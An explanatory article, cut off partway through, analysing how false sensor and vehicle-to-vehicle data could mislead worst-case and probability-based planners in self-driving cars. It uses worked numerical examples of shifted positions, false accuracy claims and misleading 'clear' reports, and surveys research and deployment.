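# False sensor and vehicle-to-vehicle data as attacks on self-driving car planners, worst-case and probability-based

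## How a connected self-driving car plans, and where false data can enter

A self-driving car uses software to steer, accelerate and brake without a human driver. A connected self-driving car also exchanges radio messages with other vehicles and roadside equipment. The software works from an estimate of where the lanes run, which road users are nearby, how fast they are moving and where they will probably be in a few seconds. Most of that estimate comes from the car's own sensors, but messages can add to it, for instance by giving the position of a car hidden around a corner.

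Someone who corrupts the estimate can change how the car drives without touching its steering or brakes. Security researchers call this attack false data injection. The attacker replaces true measurements or messages with false ones so that the receiver acts on them. The car may brake for an obstacle that is not there, or keep driving towards one that is missing from its data.

A car's vulnerability to false data depends partly on its planner, the part of the software that chooses the path. Every planner needs a rule for handling uncertainty, because sensors are never exact and other drivers are never fully predictable. A worst-case planner, which control engineers call robust, accepts a path only if it is safe for every situation in an assumed set. A probability-based planner, also called stochastic or chance-constrained, accepts a path if the estimated chance of a collision stays below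 a chosen limit. Both rules rely on assumptions about the incoming data that an attacker can violate.

### From a sensor reading to the brakes

The planning stack is the chain of software that turns sensor data into the path the car drives. For example, a delivery van might be stopped in the lane 60 metres ahead. The car's lidar, a sensor that fires laser pulses and times their echoes, records a cluster of points at that distance, and a camera records the van's rear doors. Detection software converts this data into a box with a position, a size, a label ("vehicle") and a confidence score.

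Tracking software matches the box with boxes from earlier frames and estimates its speed, which here is zero. Trackers usually need several matching detections to confirm a new object, and they keep a confirmed object briefly after the detections stop. A false detection in a single frame is therefore often dropped, but one that persists for half a second acquires a history and a velocity, as a real vehicle would.

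Prediction software then assigns probabilities to what the van might do, say 90% that it stays put and 10% that it pulls away. The planner picks a manoeuvre (stop behind the van, or move to the next lane) and computes a trajectory, which is a path with a time attached to every point. A common method is model predictive control, which *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) lists as a well-known model-based approach. The computer simulates the car a few seconds ahead and searches for the steering and acceleration that give good progress without breaking any safety condition. It executes only the first fraction of a second of this plan, then solves the problem again with fresh data. Finally, control software converts the trajectory into a steering angle, throttle and brake pressure.

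In the basic design, the trajectory planner receives only a list of objects with positions and speeds, and the controller receives only a trajectory, so neither rechecks the van against the sensor data. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, describes perception errors as propagating and growing through every later stage. For example, a modest error in position can become a large error in predicted motion, because speed is calculated from the change in position between frames. A false distance that shrinks by one metre every tenth of a second looks like an object closing at 36 km/h.

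### Modular, learned and hybrid systems

In a modular system, engineers build these stages separately and connect them. The 2026 survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* describes this as the traditional design and identifies brittle interfaces between the stages as its main weakness. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* classifies Apollo, an open-source platform started by the Chinese company Baidu, as modular.

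Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, by contrast, has run end to end since version 12, according to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), and versions 13 and 14 extend that design. Engineers train an end-to-end system as a whole, on recorded driving, to turn sensor input into driving output. Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, which opened in June 2025, uses this approach with cameras as its only sensors.

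Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses a hybrid design. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one learned component that fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects and other internal representations, and another that predicts what road users will do and generates trajectories. Engineers can train the whole system end to end, but the explicit objects remain available for inspection, and a separate onboard layer checks each trajectory before the car follows it. Waymo rejects a pure end-to-end design because it is hard to understand how such a system reaches a decision (*10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2026). Autoware, another open-source stack, also plans a hybrid. Walford (2026) reports in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that the roadmap for version 2.0 combines learned models with rule-based safety systems.

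These labels are loose. The literature usually calls the research systems UniAD and TransFuser end-to-end, but *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* places them close to the hybrid category because their training also supervises intermediate results, such as the perceived scene. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* argues more generally that such systems keep plenty of internal structure and couple it to the final driving behaviour.

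For studying attacks, it is useful to distinguish systems that contain an explicit safety condition, such as modular planners, from those that don't. A pure end-to-end network learns to drive from examples and has no identifiable step that compares a gap with a limit, so neither "worst-case" nor "probability-based" describes it very well. Either term can describe a checker that tests the network's output. Waymo's validation layer checks proposed trajectories against physical limits and traffic laws, and it would also need the positions of other road users. If those come from the same sensors the planner uses, a false object could presumably mislead both the planner and the checker. Neither Waymo post discusses deliberate attacks.

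### What the messages contain

Vehicle-to-everything (V2X) communication covers radio messages between a vehicle and anything else, including the vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) messages that cars send each other. European and North American standards bodies define separate message sets, and four message types appear often in research on attacks.

| Message | Region | What the sender reports |
|---|---|---|
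| Cooperative Awareness Message (CAM) | Europe | Its own position, speed and heading |
| Basic Safety Message (BSM) | North America | Its own position, speed, heading and brake status |
| Collective Perception Message (CPM) | Europe | Objects that its sensors have detected |
| Decentralized Environmental Notification Message (DENM) | Europe | A hazard or event, such as an accident or emergency braking |

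North American vehicles send a BSM ten times a second (Medam, 2026, *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles*), and the European standard requires at least 100 milliseconds between CAMs. A DENM is sent only when an event triggers it. Unlike the other messages, a CPM describes other road users as well as the sender. CPMs are one way to achieve collaborative perception, in which several vehicles pool sensor data or detections.

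A received message affects a car's motion only if an application turns its content into a request and that request is selected over others. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (Gaber, Wahid and colleagues, 2026) shows these steps in a traffic simulation. The receiving vehicle runs three applications. One sets a target speed from the reported motion of the vehicle ahead, another responds to DENMs about emergency braking, and a third uses reported motion to look for conflicts at junctions. An arbiter gives emergency braking requests the highest priority, followed by junction warnings, and chooses the lower speed when requests have equal priority. The selected speed changes the vehicle's motion, which its next CAM reports to all nearby receivers.

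The last step lets a false message affect vehicles that never acted on it. In one recorded sequence, a vehicle reacted to a falsified message and then accurately reported its own changed movement, and another vehicle reacted to that report. The simulated traffic had 1,870 vehicles, of which 374 were attackers and 150 could react to messages. All nine groups of attacks, comprising 76 attack profiles, produced speed requests that the arbiter selected. These results show that false messages can change how a vehicle moves. They are a poor guide to how often this would cause trouble on a road, because Gaber and colleagues switched off the simulator's safe-distance check while a message-driven command was active, whereas a real car would still have its sensors.

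### Why a valid signature can accompany a false message

The simulation also ran with message security disabled, which matters less than one might expect. North American V2X uses a Security Credential Management System, which issues certificates to enrolled vehicles. The vehicle signs each message with a secret key, and the receiver uses the certificate to check the signature. The check fails if the message was altered on the way or the sender never enrolled. Timestamps help against replay, the retransmission of an old but genuine message. To protect privacy, each vehicle rotates through short-lived certificates that don't reveal a lasting identity.

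A digital signature shows where a message came from and whether it arrived intact. It does not check whether the contents are true, so a message that gives a position wrong by 50 metres verifies exactly as well as a correct one. Medam writes that a hijacked vehicle with valid credentials "can inject semantically plausible false data indefinitely." A vehicle whose owner has tampered with its sensors can do the same, as can an untampered vehicle whose satellite receiver is under attack.

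The remedy researchers propose is misbehaviour detection, which checks authenticated messages for implausible or contradictory content. A car that reports jumping 200 metres in a tenth of a second is easy to catch. The field is active but unsettled. According to the US Department of Transportation newsletter *Georgia Event Showcases New Multimodal Trip Planning Tool* (2026), the federal highway agency scheduled tests of misbehaviour detection for BSMs across several vendors' equipment at an industry event in June 2026.

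A receiver that discards suspicious messages will sometimes discard a real emergency-braking alert, and at ten messages a second there is no time to ask a human. Medam proposes passing uncertain cases to a roadside computer, which would compare reports from several vehicles and return a result within 50 milliseconds. This design has not been tested experimentally, and it requires a roadside unit within range.

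### How much V2X is in use

Europe has the largest fleet with a clear public count. Volkswagen has fitted its version of V2X, sold as Car2X, to more than two million cars for the European market, according to its *A milestone for greater road safety*. Its software subsidiary, CARIAD, gives a figure of 2.3 million in *45.000 fewer crashes. It starts with a signal* (2025). The radios reach up to 800 metres, and the main user has to activate the function. It mostly shows the driver warnings, but with the optional driver-assistance system Travel Assist, the car can also slow down for the end of a traffic queue that is not yet in view.

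The European Commission adopted a regulation on these services in 2019, but Parliament and Council objected and it never entered into force, according to the Commission's *Implementation of Directive 2010/40/EU* (2026). Work on a replacement was still at an early stage, with a first workshop held in June 2025 and a Commission study planned to start in 2026. Several countries nevertheless run operational services on common specifications.

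Deployments in the United States are smaller and mostly warn drivers or give buses, snowplows and emergency vehicles priority at traffic lights, according to USDOT's *Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Technology* (2024, updated December 2025). USDOT's $60 million flagship programme has three sites. The Texas and Utah sites held demonstrations in July and August 2026 to show that their systems were ready, and USDOT's *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone* (2026) put Arizona's later in the year. The Arizona plan, in USDOT slides, calls for 750 roadside units and 400 units in fleet vehicles. In the same 2026 notice, USDOT invited bids for up to $5 million to build prototypes of cooperative driving automation, in which cars would use connectivity for automated driving itself, which suggests that this technology is not yet on sale.

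China has built the most infrastructure. Its 20 pilot cities had more than 60,000 roadside and other devices serving over 100,000 vehicles by July 2026, according to the Internet Info Agency (2026). Carmakers have been slower. The analyst firm TechInsights estimates in *China C-V2X* (2026) that around 4% of vehicles had the technology in 2025, and forecasts about 25% by 2030 if the government tightens its mandates.

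A few production vehicles plan on V2X in a narrow sense. A Volkswagen with Travel Assist, for example, changes speed in response to a received message, with a human driver responsible for the result. There is little sign that driverless cars use V2X for planning. Waymo's description of its inputs lists cameras, lidar, radar and high-definition maps, but not V2X. Attacks on a fully automated planner through V2V messages therefore target a design that researchers have studied far more than companies have deployed, while sensor attacks target equipment already used in cars that carry passengers.

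### Four attackers

What an attacker controls decides where in the stack the false data enters, and how much skill or access the attack takes.

Some attackers control only objects or vehicles on the road. They place something at the roadside, put stickers on a traffic sign or drive their own car misleadingly. The victim's sensors correctly record what is there, but the software misinterprets it. Cryptography doesn't prevent these attacks because no data is forged. Li and colleagues list such attacks on road-sign recognition from as early as 2018.

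Other attackers interfere with a sensor's input. They can jam it, drowning out the real signal so that the sensor returns nothing useful, or spoof it, supplying a false signal that the sensor processes as real. Lidar measures distance by timing echoes, so laser light that reaches the receiver at the right moment can register as a surface in empty space. Radar has a similar weakness with radio waves. A satellite-navigation receiver can lock on to counterfeit signals and compute a false position, which a connected car then broadcasts to its neighbours under its own valid signature.

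An attacker can make a stereo camera system misjudge distance without forging a signal. The system finds the same point in the images from two cameras and computes its distance as Z = fB/d, where f is the focal length, B the spacing between the cameras and d the shift of the point from one image to the other. On a repeating pattern, one stripe looks much like the next, so the software can match the wrong pair, get the wrong d, and report an obstacle as much nearer or farther than it is. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes how a team led by Sara Rampazzi projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system placed part of that vehicle closer than it was, by enough to trigger automatic braking.

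The team found the flaw in both conventional algorithms and AI models, across several sensors, and a small, well-placed pattern was enough to trigger it. An ordinary striped fence can cause the same error without an attacker. The team also developed defences that make the software recognise repeated patterns or respond to them differently, and tested the approach in simulation and with a real vehicle on a closed site. The result fits two of the categories here, because a pattern on a bumper is both an object on the road and a manipulated sensor input.

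An insider attacker sends false content from a vehicle with valid credentials. The message skips the detection stage because it already describes an object with a position and a speed. In a Sybil attack, one sender poses as many vehicles and can make an empty road appear full of traffic. A ghost object is a road user that appears in the data but does not exist. Lidar spoofing can also create one, but the spoofer has to get a signal into the victim's sensor, while the insider only has to be within radio range.

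The remaining attacker is inside the victim's internal network, where dozens of small computers exchange sensor readings and commands. Most cars use a standard called CAN for this, and CAN XL is its successor for future vehicles. Georgia Tech's *Study Uncovers Security Weaknesses in Next-Generation Vehicle Technology* (2026) reports seven previously unknown flaws in CAN XL, which researchers from Georgia Tech and two other institutions confirmed on commercial hardware. To exploit them, an attacker must already control a computer on the network. The attacker can then intercept and replace messages, send different information to different systems, or take a chosen computer offline. The flaws are in the standard itself, so every device that follows it has them. Few production vehicles use CAN XL yet, so there is still time to change the standard.

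This last attacker, who has access to the car's internal network, can forge a brake command without deceiving the software that would normally issue it. No planner, worst-case or probability-based, can defend against that. The choice between the two matters when the attacker instead replaces sensor data and leaves the commands alone.

### The two safety conditions

Write u for the planned trajectory and w for everything the planner cannot know exactly, such as sensor errors and the future behaviour of other drivers. Let g(u, w) be the room to spare, in metres, at the tightest moment of the manoeuvre. A negative value means that the car has come too close to something. A worst-case planner accepts u only if

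g(u, w) ≥ 0 for every w in W.

W is the uncertainty set, the range of errors or behaviours that the planner assumes possible. For the standing van, it might include every position within a metre of the measured one and every acceleration up to a stated limit. The van's reachable set is every place it could occupy within a given time under those limits, and the planner keeps the car's path clear of all of it. A larger W accounts for more errors and behaviours but leaves the car less road to use. If W is large enough, no moving trajectory passes the test and the car stays where it is.

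A probability-based planner accepts u if

P(g(u, w) ≥ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

This is a chance constraint. With δ = 0.01, the planned manoeuvre must be safe with a probability of at least 99%. The planner needs a probability distribution for w instead of a set. If the only uncertainty is a bell-shaped error in the measured distance, the 99% requirement means a margin of about 2.3 standard deviations. Very unlikely events no longer rule out a manoeuvre, which makes this approach attractive in dense traffic, where somebody could always do something absurd. The limit applies to one plan over the few seconds it covers, so δ = 0.01 does not mean one collision in a hundred trips. Most plans have a risk far below the limit, and the car replaces each plan long before completing it.

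Each formula's guarantee is conditional. The worst-case guarantee covers every w in W, so it fails to apply if the true w lies outside W. The P in the chance constraint is an estimate from a model of noise and behaviour, usually fitted to data in which nobody was trying to cause a crash. Both formulas also have a simpler weakness, because g measures distance only to objects in the car's data. If an attacker removes the van from that data, g no longer includes it, and neither a large W nor a tiny δ will keep the car from driving into it.

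### False alarm and false reassurance

False data can cause harm in two ways. One is a false alarm, in which the car stops or swerves needlessly in response to a danger that does not exist. In the University of Florida account, Rampazzi gives the example of hard braking that creates a hazard for the vehicles behind. If the false danger persists, the car may stay where it is or abandon its trip. Researchers call that outcome semantic denial of service. The software has not crashed, and the planner is handling the data it has as its designers intended.

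False reassurance is the opposite: a real danger is missing from the data or looks milder than it is. Gaber and colleagues give two examples with CAMs. In one, a leading vehicle reports a false speed or position, so the one behind fails to slow in time. In the other, a vehicle approaching a junction sends reports that make the risk look small, and the receiver drives into its path.

One technique can often cause both false alarms and false reassurance. For example, a pattern that makes a car look too near to a stereo camera will make it look too far away if the pattern's spacing is changed. For V2X messages, the balance between the two depends on how the car is designed to respond when a message and its own sensors disagree. If messages can add objects to the car's data but can never delete or relax anything its sensors have found, an insider can still cause false alarms, especially with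 ghost objects in places the sensors cannot see. False reassurance becomes harder but remains possible. A car that would normally creep up to a blind junction may take it faster because false messages show the crossing road to be clear, and its sensors cannot see the road to contradict them.

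## The same false report given to both kinds of planner

Suppose a car is approaching a vehicle that has broken down just past a bend. The car's sensors cannot detect the vehicle yet, so the vehicle's position comes only from a V2V message. The example and its numbers are made up, but the example is simple enough that we can calculate exactly how a false message affects each kind of planner.

Even messages from honest senders contain small errors. *Fusion or Confusion?* (2026) attributes these errors to noise in the sender's sensors and to satellite positioning. We assume that the total error along the road follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation, σ, of 0.5 m. Both planners aim to stop some margin m short of the obstacle's reported position. A plan violates the safety condition if its stopping point lies beyond the obstacle's true near edge.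 Real planners usually keep some extra clearance, so a violation would not always mean a crash.

With a 1% risk limit, the probability-based planner keeps a margin of m = 2.33σ = 2.33 × 0.5 = 1.16 m. Published planners use the same idea in more dimensions. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with a Safety Guarantee for Automated Driving* (Brüdigam, Olbrich and colleagues, 2020) draws a rectangle around each nearby vehicle and enlarges it by a multiple of σ. *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (Liu, Ma and Chen, 2025) shrinks the region the controlled vehicle may use, which amounts to enlarging the obstacles.

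A worst-case planner needs a maximum error, but a normal distribution doesn't have one. As *Probabilistic Collision Constraint for Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2021) points out, a normal distribution gives an obstacle some probability of being anywhere. The designer therefore has to choose a cut-off. Here it is 3σ, or 1.5 m, which errors in honest reports exceed in the dangerous direction about 0.1% of the time.

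### A shifted position

Now an attacker shifts the reported position by b = 1 m, so that the obstacle seems farther away than it is. The true chance of a violation is

P(violation) = Φ((b − m)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. For the probability-based planner this is Φ(−0.33), so the risk rises from 1% to about 37%. For the worst-case planner it is Φ(−1), and the risk rises from about 0.1% to 16%.

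The worst-case planner keeps its guarantee only if the bound covers the noise and the attack together, which here means 2.5 m. It must then apply this larger margin on every trip, attacked or not. Stopping a metre earlier makes little difference, but an extra metre of sideways clearance can make a road impassable. With a 1.5 m margin, a car 1.9 m wide can just pass an obstacle at the edge of a 3.5 m lane, but with 2.5 m it would have to leave the lane.

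A larger bound also helps only up to a limit. With the 2.5 m bound, a 2 m shift brings the risk back to 16%. *Cyber-Resilient Data-Driven Event-Triggered Secure Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a similar pattern in a controller that estimates and cancels false steering or speed commands up to an assumed size. Beyond that size, its tracking error grows in proportion to the excess. The guarantee holds only up to the bound, though performance may decline gradually beyond it.

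A false speed can do more damage than a false position. A car that is faster than the vehicle ahead needs a longer gap, because it would travel farther if both braked as hard as possible. Brüdigam and colleagues build this into both parts of their planner. The extra distance is (v² − v_ahead²)/2a, where v and v_ahead are the two speeds and a is the braking rate. If a car at 20 m/s can brake at 8 m/s² and the vehicle ahead is doing 10 m/s, the car needs an extra 18.8 m. If that vehicle falsely reports 15 m/s, the planner allows only 10.9 m, nearly 8 m too little. A bound on position error doesn't protect against a false speed, so a worst-case planner needs a separate bound on speed.

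### A false claim of accuracy

The attacker can also leave the reported position unchanged and lie about its accuracy. European messages have a field for the estimated accuracy, which *ITS CDD*, the data dictionary of the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, defines as an ellipse at 95% confidence. If errors are equal in all directions, the ellipse is a circle with a radius of 2.45σ, so an honest sender in the example would report about 1.2 m.

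The sender supplies that figure. According to GPS World, the accuracy reported in the North American BSM is also the device's own estimate of its error. A valid signature doesn't show that either this figure or the position itself is correct.

Suppose the sender claims σ = 0.1 m when the true value is still 0.5 m. The probability-based planner shrinks its margin to 0.23 m, and the true risk rises to about 32%. That is almost as bad as the 1 m shift, even though the reported position is as accurate as in an honest message. If the sender claims σ = 3 m instead, the margin grows to 7 m, and the car stops far too early or does not pass.

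Neither claim affects the worst-case planner if its 1.5 m bound is fixed, as the table assumes. If the planner instead sets the bound at three times the reported σ, the claim of 0.1 m leaves it with a 0.3 m margin and a risk of 27%.

| Message | Margin with 1% limit | True risk | Margin with fixed bound | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.16 m | 1% | 1.5 m | 0.1% |
| Position shifted by 1 m | 1.16 m | 37% | 1.5 m | 16% |
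| σ claimed as 0.1 m | 0.23 m | 32% | 1.5 m | 0.1% |
| Both of these lies | 0.23 m | 94% | 1.5 m | 16% |
| σ claimed as 3 m | 7.0 m | almost 0 | 1.5 m | 0.1% |

The 7 m result depends on how the planner computes risk. Some methods add up the probability that the obstacle is in the exact area where it would touch the vehicle. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) describes an effect in these methods called probability dilution. As the stated uncertainty grows, the computed collision risk first rises and then falls, because the probability spreads over so large an area that little of it remains where a collision would happen.

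Balch and colleagues write about satellites, but the same calculation applies to cars. Suppose a car is predicted to pass 5 m from a cyclist, and they collide if their centres come within 1 m of each other. With equal uncertainty in both directions, a claimed σ of 3 m gives a computed risk of about 1.4%, which is over the limit. A claimed σ of 10 m gives about 0.4%, so the planner proceeds. Exaggerating the uncertainty therefore makes this kind of probability-based planner proceed, though it makes another kind stop. Balch and colleagues recommend acting whenever the uncertainty ellipses overlap, which avoids the problem and is much closer to what a worst-case planner does.

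The car's own sensor may not protect it, even if it detects the obstacle. The standard way to combine two measurements weights each by 1/σ². If the car's sensor has σ = 0.5 m and the message reports σ = 0.1 m, the message gets 96% of the weight. A 1 m error in the message's position then moves the combined position by 0.96 m, while the margin falls to 0.23 m.

Engineers know that overconfident fusion can happen by mistake. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) warns against combining data from several vehicles as if their relative positions were known exactly, and recommends a cautious method called covariance intersection when reports may share the same errors. *A Novel Probabilistic V2X Data Fusion Framework for Cooperative Perception* (2022) uses this method to combine V2X reports, and its test vehicle used the result to plan its path around pedestrians. Covariance intersection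 prevents a car from counting the same evidence twice, but it takes each report's stated accuracy as given. For a single coordinate, when the aim is the smallest combined variance, it uses only the report with the smallest stated variance, which in this example is the false one.

### A hidden junction

In the example so far, the car knows that an obstacle exists. Suppose instead that it is waiting at a junction where a wall hides the crossing road. Based on experience, the chance that a car is coming is 10%. Another vehicle that can see the road reports that it is clear. Such a report is realistic because a CPM can describe free space as well as objects.

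The planner trusts the sender to be right 95% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a car is coming despite the report is

(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.6%.

This is below the 1% limit, so the probability-based planner proceeds. If the report is false, the vehicle drives into the path of a car. A worst-case planner that never accepts a "clear" report from others keeps waiting, or creeps forward until its own sensors can see the road. In nine cases out of ten the wait is unnecessary, and the planner loses most of the benefit V2X could offer at this junction.

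A false "occupied" report raises the estimate to 68%, and both planners wait. At the hidden junction, the worst-case planner would have waited anyway. The false report does more harm where the car would otherwise have gone, such as a junction with a good view, if the planner lets a message add an object that the car's sensors don't detect. *CATS* (2025), which presents a security framework for shared perception, includes a staged attack using a false report of this kind, with a phantom vehicle running a red light.

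Suppressing messages can also mislead a planner, and the test framework of Gaber and colleagues can suppress a vehicle's CAMs as well as alter them. If every car sent messages and receivers heard 95% of the senders nearby, hearing nothing would lower the estimate from 10% to about 0.6%, as much as a "clear" report does. If only 4% of cars had the radios, as TechInsights estimates for China in 2025, hearing nothing would lower the estimate only to 9.7%. Suppressing messages would therefore become more useful to an attacker as V2X spreads.

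### Allowing for liars

*CATS* points out that most work on shared perception assumes the other vehicle is trustworthy. The 95% in the junction example accounts for the chance that the sender is mistaken, but not for the chance that it is lying. A probability-based planner can drop the assumption of trustworthiness without becoming a worst-case planner.

If the probability-based planner's model assumes that 10% of senders always report the opposite of the truth, the chance of receiving a "clear" report when a car is coming rises from 5% to 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 = 14.5%. The chance of receiving one when the road is empty is 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5%. After a "clear" report, there is therefore still a 1.8% chance of a crossing car, so the planner waits.

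If the planner assumes that more than about 3.5% of senders are liars, one "clear" report can no longer bring the risk under 1%. The car then also waits after honest reports, which are the great majority. The change does little against false alarms, because the estimated risk after an "occupied" report is still 40%, far above the limit, so the car stops as it did before.

After a second "clear" report, the car's decision depends on whether the planner treats the two senders as independent. If it does, the estimate falls to 0.3% and the car goes. But in a Sybil attack, one liar can pose as both senders. If the planner allows a 10% chance that both reports come from the same liar, the estimate falls only to 1.4% and the car waits.

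The 10% is hard to justify. Engineers can measure a sensor's error rate in advance, and it should stay roughly the same next month, but the share of senders making false reports could be close to zero for years and then jump at one junction because somebody decides to attack it. The number is better read as a choice about how much to trust unknown senders than as a measured frequency.

Some evidence suggests that distrusting the data can reduce both kinds of error at once. *Intent-First Aerial V2V for Tactical Coordination and Separation* (2026) studied aircraft under corrupted satellite positioning and counted false clearances separately from false conflicts. In one condition, a controller without the protections had 44,551 false clearances and 48,704 false conflicts. Across matched conditions, the protected controller had 8,478 fewer false clearances and 9,738 fewer false conflicts. It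 combined wider uncertainty with authentication, freshness checks and a cautious fallback mode, so the result doesn't show how much the wider uncertainty contributed.

### Why a chosen error differs from a random one

The examples support a general argument:

1. Noise does not choose its direction or its moment. An attacker does.
2. A safety guarantee covers only the errors that its model includes.
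3. The usual models include noise but not attackers.
4. So the guaranteed level of risk does not apply to a car under attack.

Security engineers have distinguished random noise from deliberate attacks for decades. Anderson and Needham, in *Programming Satan’s Computer*, compared designing protocols against a hostile opponent to programming a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment." Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, contrasts this with programming Murphy's computer, where the program only has to survive random faults.

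In the broken-down-vehicle example, honest errors place the obstacle at least 1 m too far away in about 2.3% of messages, while an attacker does so in every message. The 0.6% at the junction is an average over all the times a car receives a "clear" message, but an attacker who wants a crash can choose the moment and send a false "clear" only when another car is coming.

Averaging repeated messages tends to cancel random errors but not a constant false shift, so more data can also make a planner more confident in a false position. At ten messages a second, the car has ten reports of the stationary obstacle after one second. If their errors are independent, averaging reduces σ from 0.5 m to 0.16 m, and the probability-based planner cuts its margin to 0.37 m. This is sensible if the senders are honest, but a constant 1 m shift then makes a violation practically certain, compared with a 37% chance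 after a single message. If the worst-case planner uses the same average but keeps its 1.5 m bound, its risk under the same shift falls from 16% to under 0.1%. The effect of averaging would be weaker in practice, because satellite errors drift slowly and consecutive messages share much of the same error.

The safety proof in *Safe Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (Brüdigam, Jacumet and colleagues, 2022) assumes that errors are independent, follow the same distribution at every step and stay inside a known set. An attacker can violate all three assumptions. Liu and colleagues guarantee safety over a whole trajectory, which is stronger than the more common guarantee for each instant separately, but only for disturbances that average zero, so their guarantee does not cover the 1 m shift. The 2020 planner by Brüdigam and colleagues also assumes that other drivers obey certain traffic rules.

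False data can undermine a planner's calculation as well as its result. *Event-Driven Safe and Resilient Control of Automated and Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) studies controllers that choose each action by solving an optimisation problem with safety constraints. It finds that such designs may assume benign conditions, and that injected data can invalidate the constrained problem. The paper redesigns the safety mechanism so that it works when false data is injected.

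Treating the attack as additional noise may not repair the models. *Secure Estimation for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles against Adversarial Cyber Attacks* (2016) predicts that this approach will fail for the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking positions from noisy measurements, when the attack does not resemble normal noise. The paper's alternative assumes nothing about the size or pattern of the false values. It relies on most sensors being free of attack, and it sometimes fails as the attacker corrupts more of them.

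The same idea works with ordinary numbers. If one of three independent sources reports a false position, the middle value is either a genuine report or falls between the two genuine ones, so a wildly false report cannot move it far. The car in the example has only one source, so it has no way to calculate whether the report is false. Even with several sources, some error remains. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) derives a minimum error that no estimator can avoid under attack.

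Under attack, neither the 1% figure nor the "safe for every case" guarantee indicates how likely a crash is, though a crash may still be unlikely. Guarantees against attackers are possible, but someone has to decide in advance which attacks they include. A bound of 2.5 m covers a 1 m shift, and a model that allows for deliberately false reports covers some of them.

### Is the difference only the size of the margin?

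One could object that the two planners differ only in their settings. The worst-case planner did better against the 1 m shift because it started with 1.5 m of margin instead of 1.16 m. With its limit lowered from 1% to 0.13%, the probability-based planner would also keep 1.5 m and face the same 16% risk.

The objection is correct for that attack, and a theorem supports it. *Chance Constraint Tuning for Optimal Power Flow* (2020), a paper about electricity grids, shows that with normal errors and linear constraints, a chance constraint is exactly equivalent to a worst-case constraint over an ellipsoid of a suitable size. At 1%, the ellipsoid extends to 2.33σ. The survey *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) describes the same link in worst-case design, where designers use a desired probability to choose the size of an uncertainty set. The two categories also overlap. The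 probability-based planner by Brüdigam and colleagues looks for a region that contains the other vehicle in both length and width. In two dimensions, 99% requires a margin of 3.03σ, or 1.52 m in the example, which is slightly larger than the worst-case margin.

The objection fails for false confidence, because there the attacker changes the σ that the margin multiplies. A bigger multiplier does not reliably fix this. *Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Flexibility Planning for Integrated Energy System* (2021), from yet another field, uses a constraint that holds for every distribution with a given mean and variance. At a 1% limit the multiplier is 9.95, so the margin in the example grows from 1.16 m to almost 5 m, which easily absorbs a 1 m shift. But if the sender also claims σ = 0.1 m, the margin falls to 1 m and the risk is about 50%. Under the same report, the fixed 1.5 m bound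 keeps the risk to 16%, though it is less than a third of the almost 5 m margin.

At the hidden junction, there is no margin to enlarge. If a designer lowered the risk limit to 0.1%, one "clear" report would no longer be enough, but two would, because the simple model, which doesn't account for liars, would then put the risk at 0.03%. Enough false reports can bring that model's risk estimate below any limit above zero, and a Sybil attacker can supply them. The planner that never accepts "clear" from others has a rule about which evidence may remove a danger, not just a stricter limit.

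A probability-based planner can also ignore "clear" reports, or cap the accuracy it assigns to any report at a fixed value. A worst-case planner can lose its advantage if it takes its bound from the message or learns its uncertainty set from data an attacker can influence. A planner's exposure to false confidence and false "clear" reports therefore depends less on which kind of planner it is than on whether a sender can shrink its safety margin or make it drop an obstacle.

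## Roadside objects that make a cautious planner stop

An attacker can sometimes stop a self-driving car without using false data. With some planners, two cardboard boxes beside an empty lane are enough, even if the car's sensors measure both perfectly. The planner keeps so much room around the boxes that the car has no space to pass.

Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Too Afraid to Drive*, used a testing tool called PlanFuzz to search for such flaws in planning modules from Apollo 3.0, Apollo 5.0 and Autoware.AI 1.14. All three use hand-written rules to make high-level decisions, such as whether to cruise, stop or change lanes. The team looked for semantic denial of service, which they define to include emergency stops, permanent stops and abandoning a turn or lane change that the route requires.

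The attacker in the PlanFuzz study can only add ordinary things to the scene, such as boxes, parked bicycles, pedestrians and lawfully driven cars, and cannot tamper with the victim's sensors or software. To keep perception errors out of the search, PlanFuzz gave the planners each object's true position, size and type.

### Defining needless caution

A tool that looks for crashes can check whether two vehicles touched. Needless caution is harder to recognise, because stopping is often correct, for example when a box is in the middle of the road. Wan and colleagues therefore wrote planning invariants. Each invariant specifies a driving scenario, constraints on the added objects, and a decision that the planner should not give up while the objects meet those constraints. For following a lane, the invariant is

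if C(x) holds for every added object x, the planner does not stop.

The condition C(x) depends on the type of object. Every corner of a static object must be outside the lane. A pedestrian must be off the road and show no intention of entering it. A vehicle must either stay in another lane or follow the self-driving car at a safe distance, without going faster. These constraints are based on common driving norms, such as those in a driver's handbook, and cover eight scenarios, including junctions, lane changes and parking.

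A careful human might also slow down for a box a centimetre outside the lane, so the invariants are more convincing as a test for permanent stops than for braking.

### How the search works

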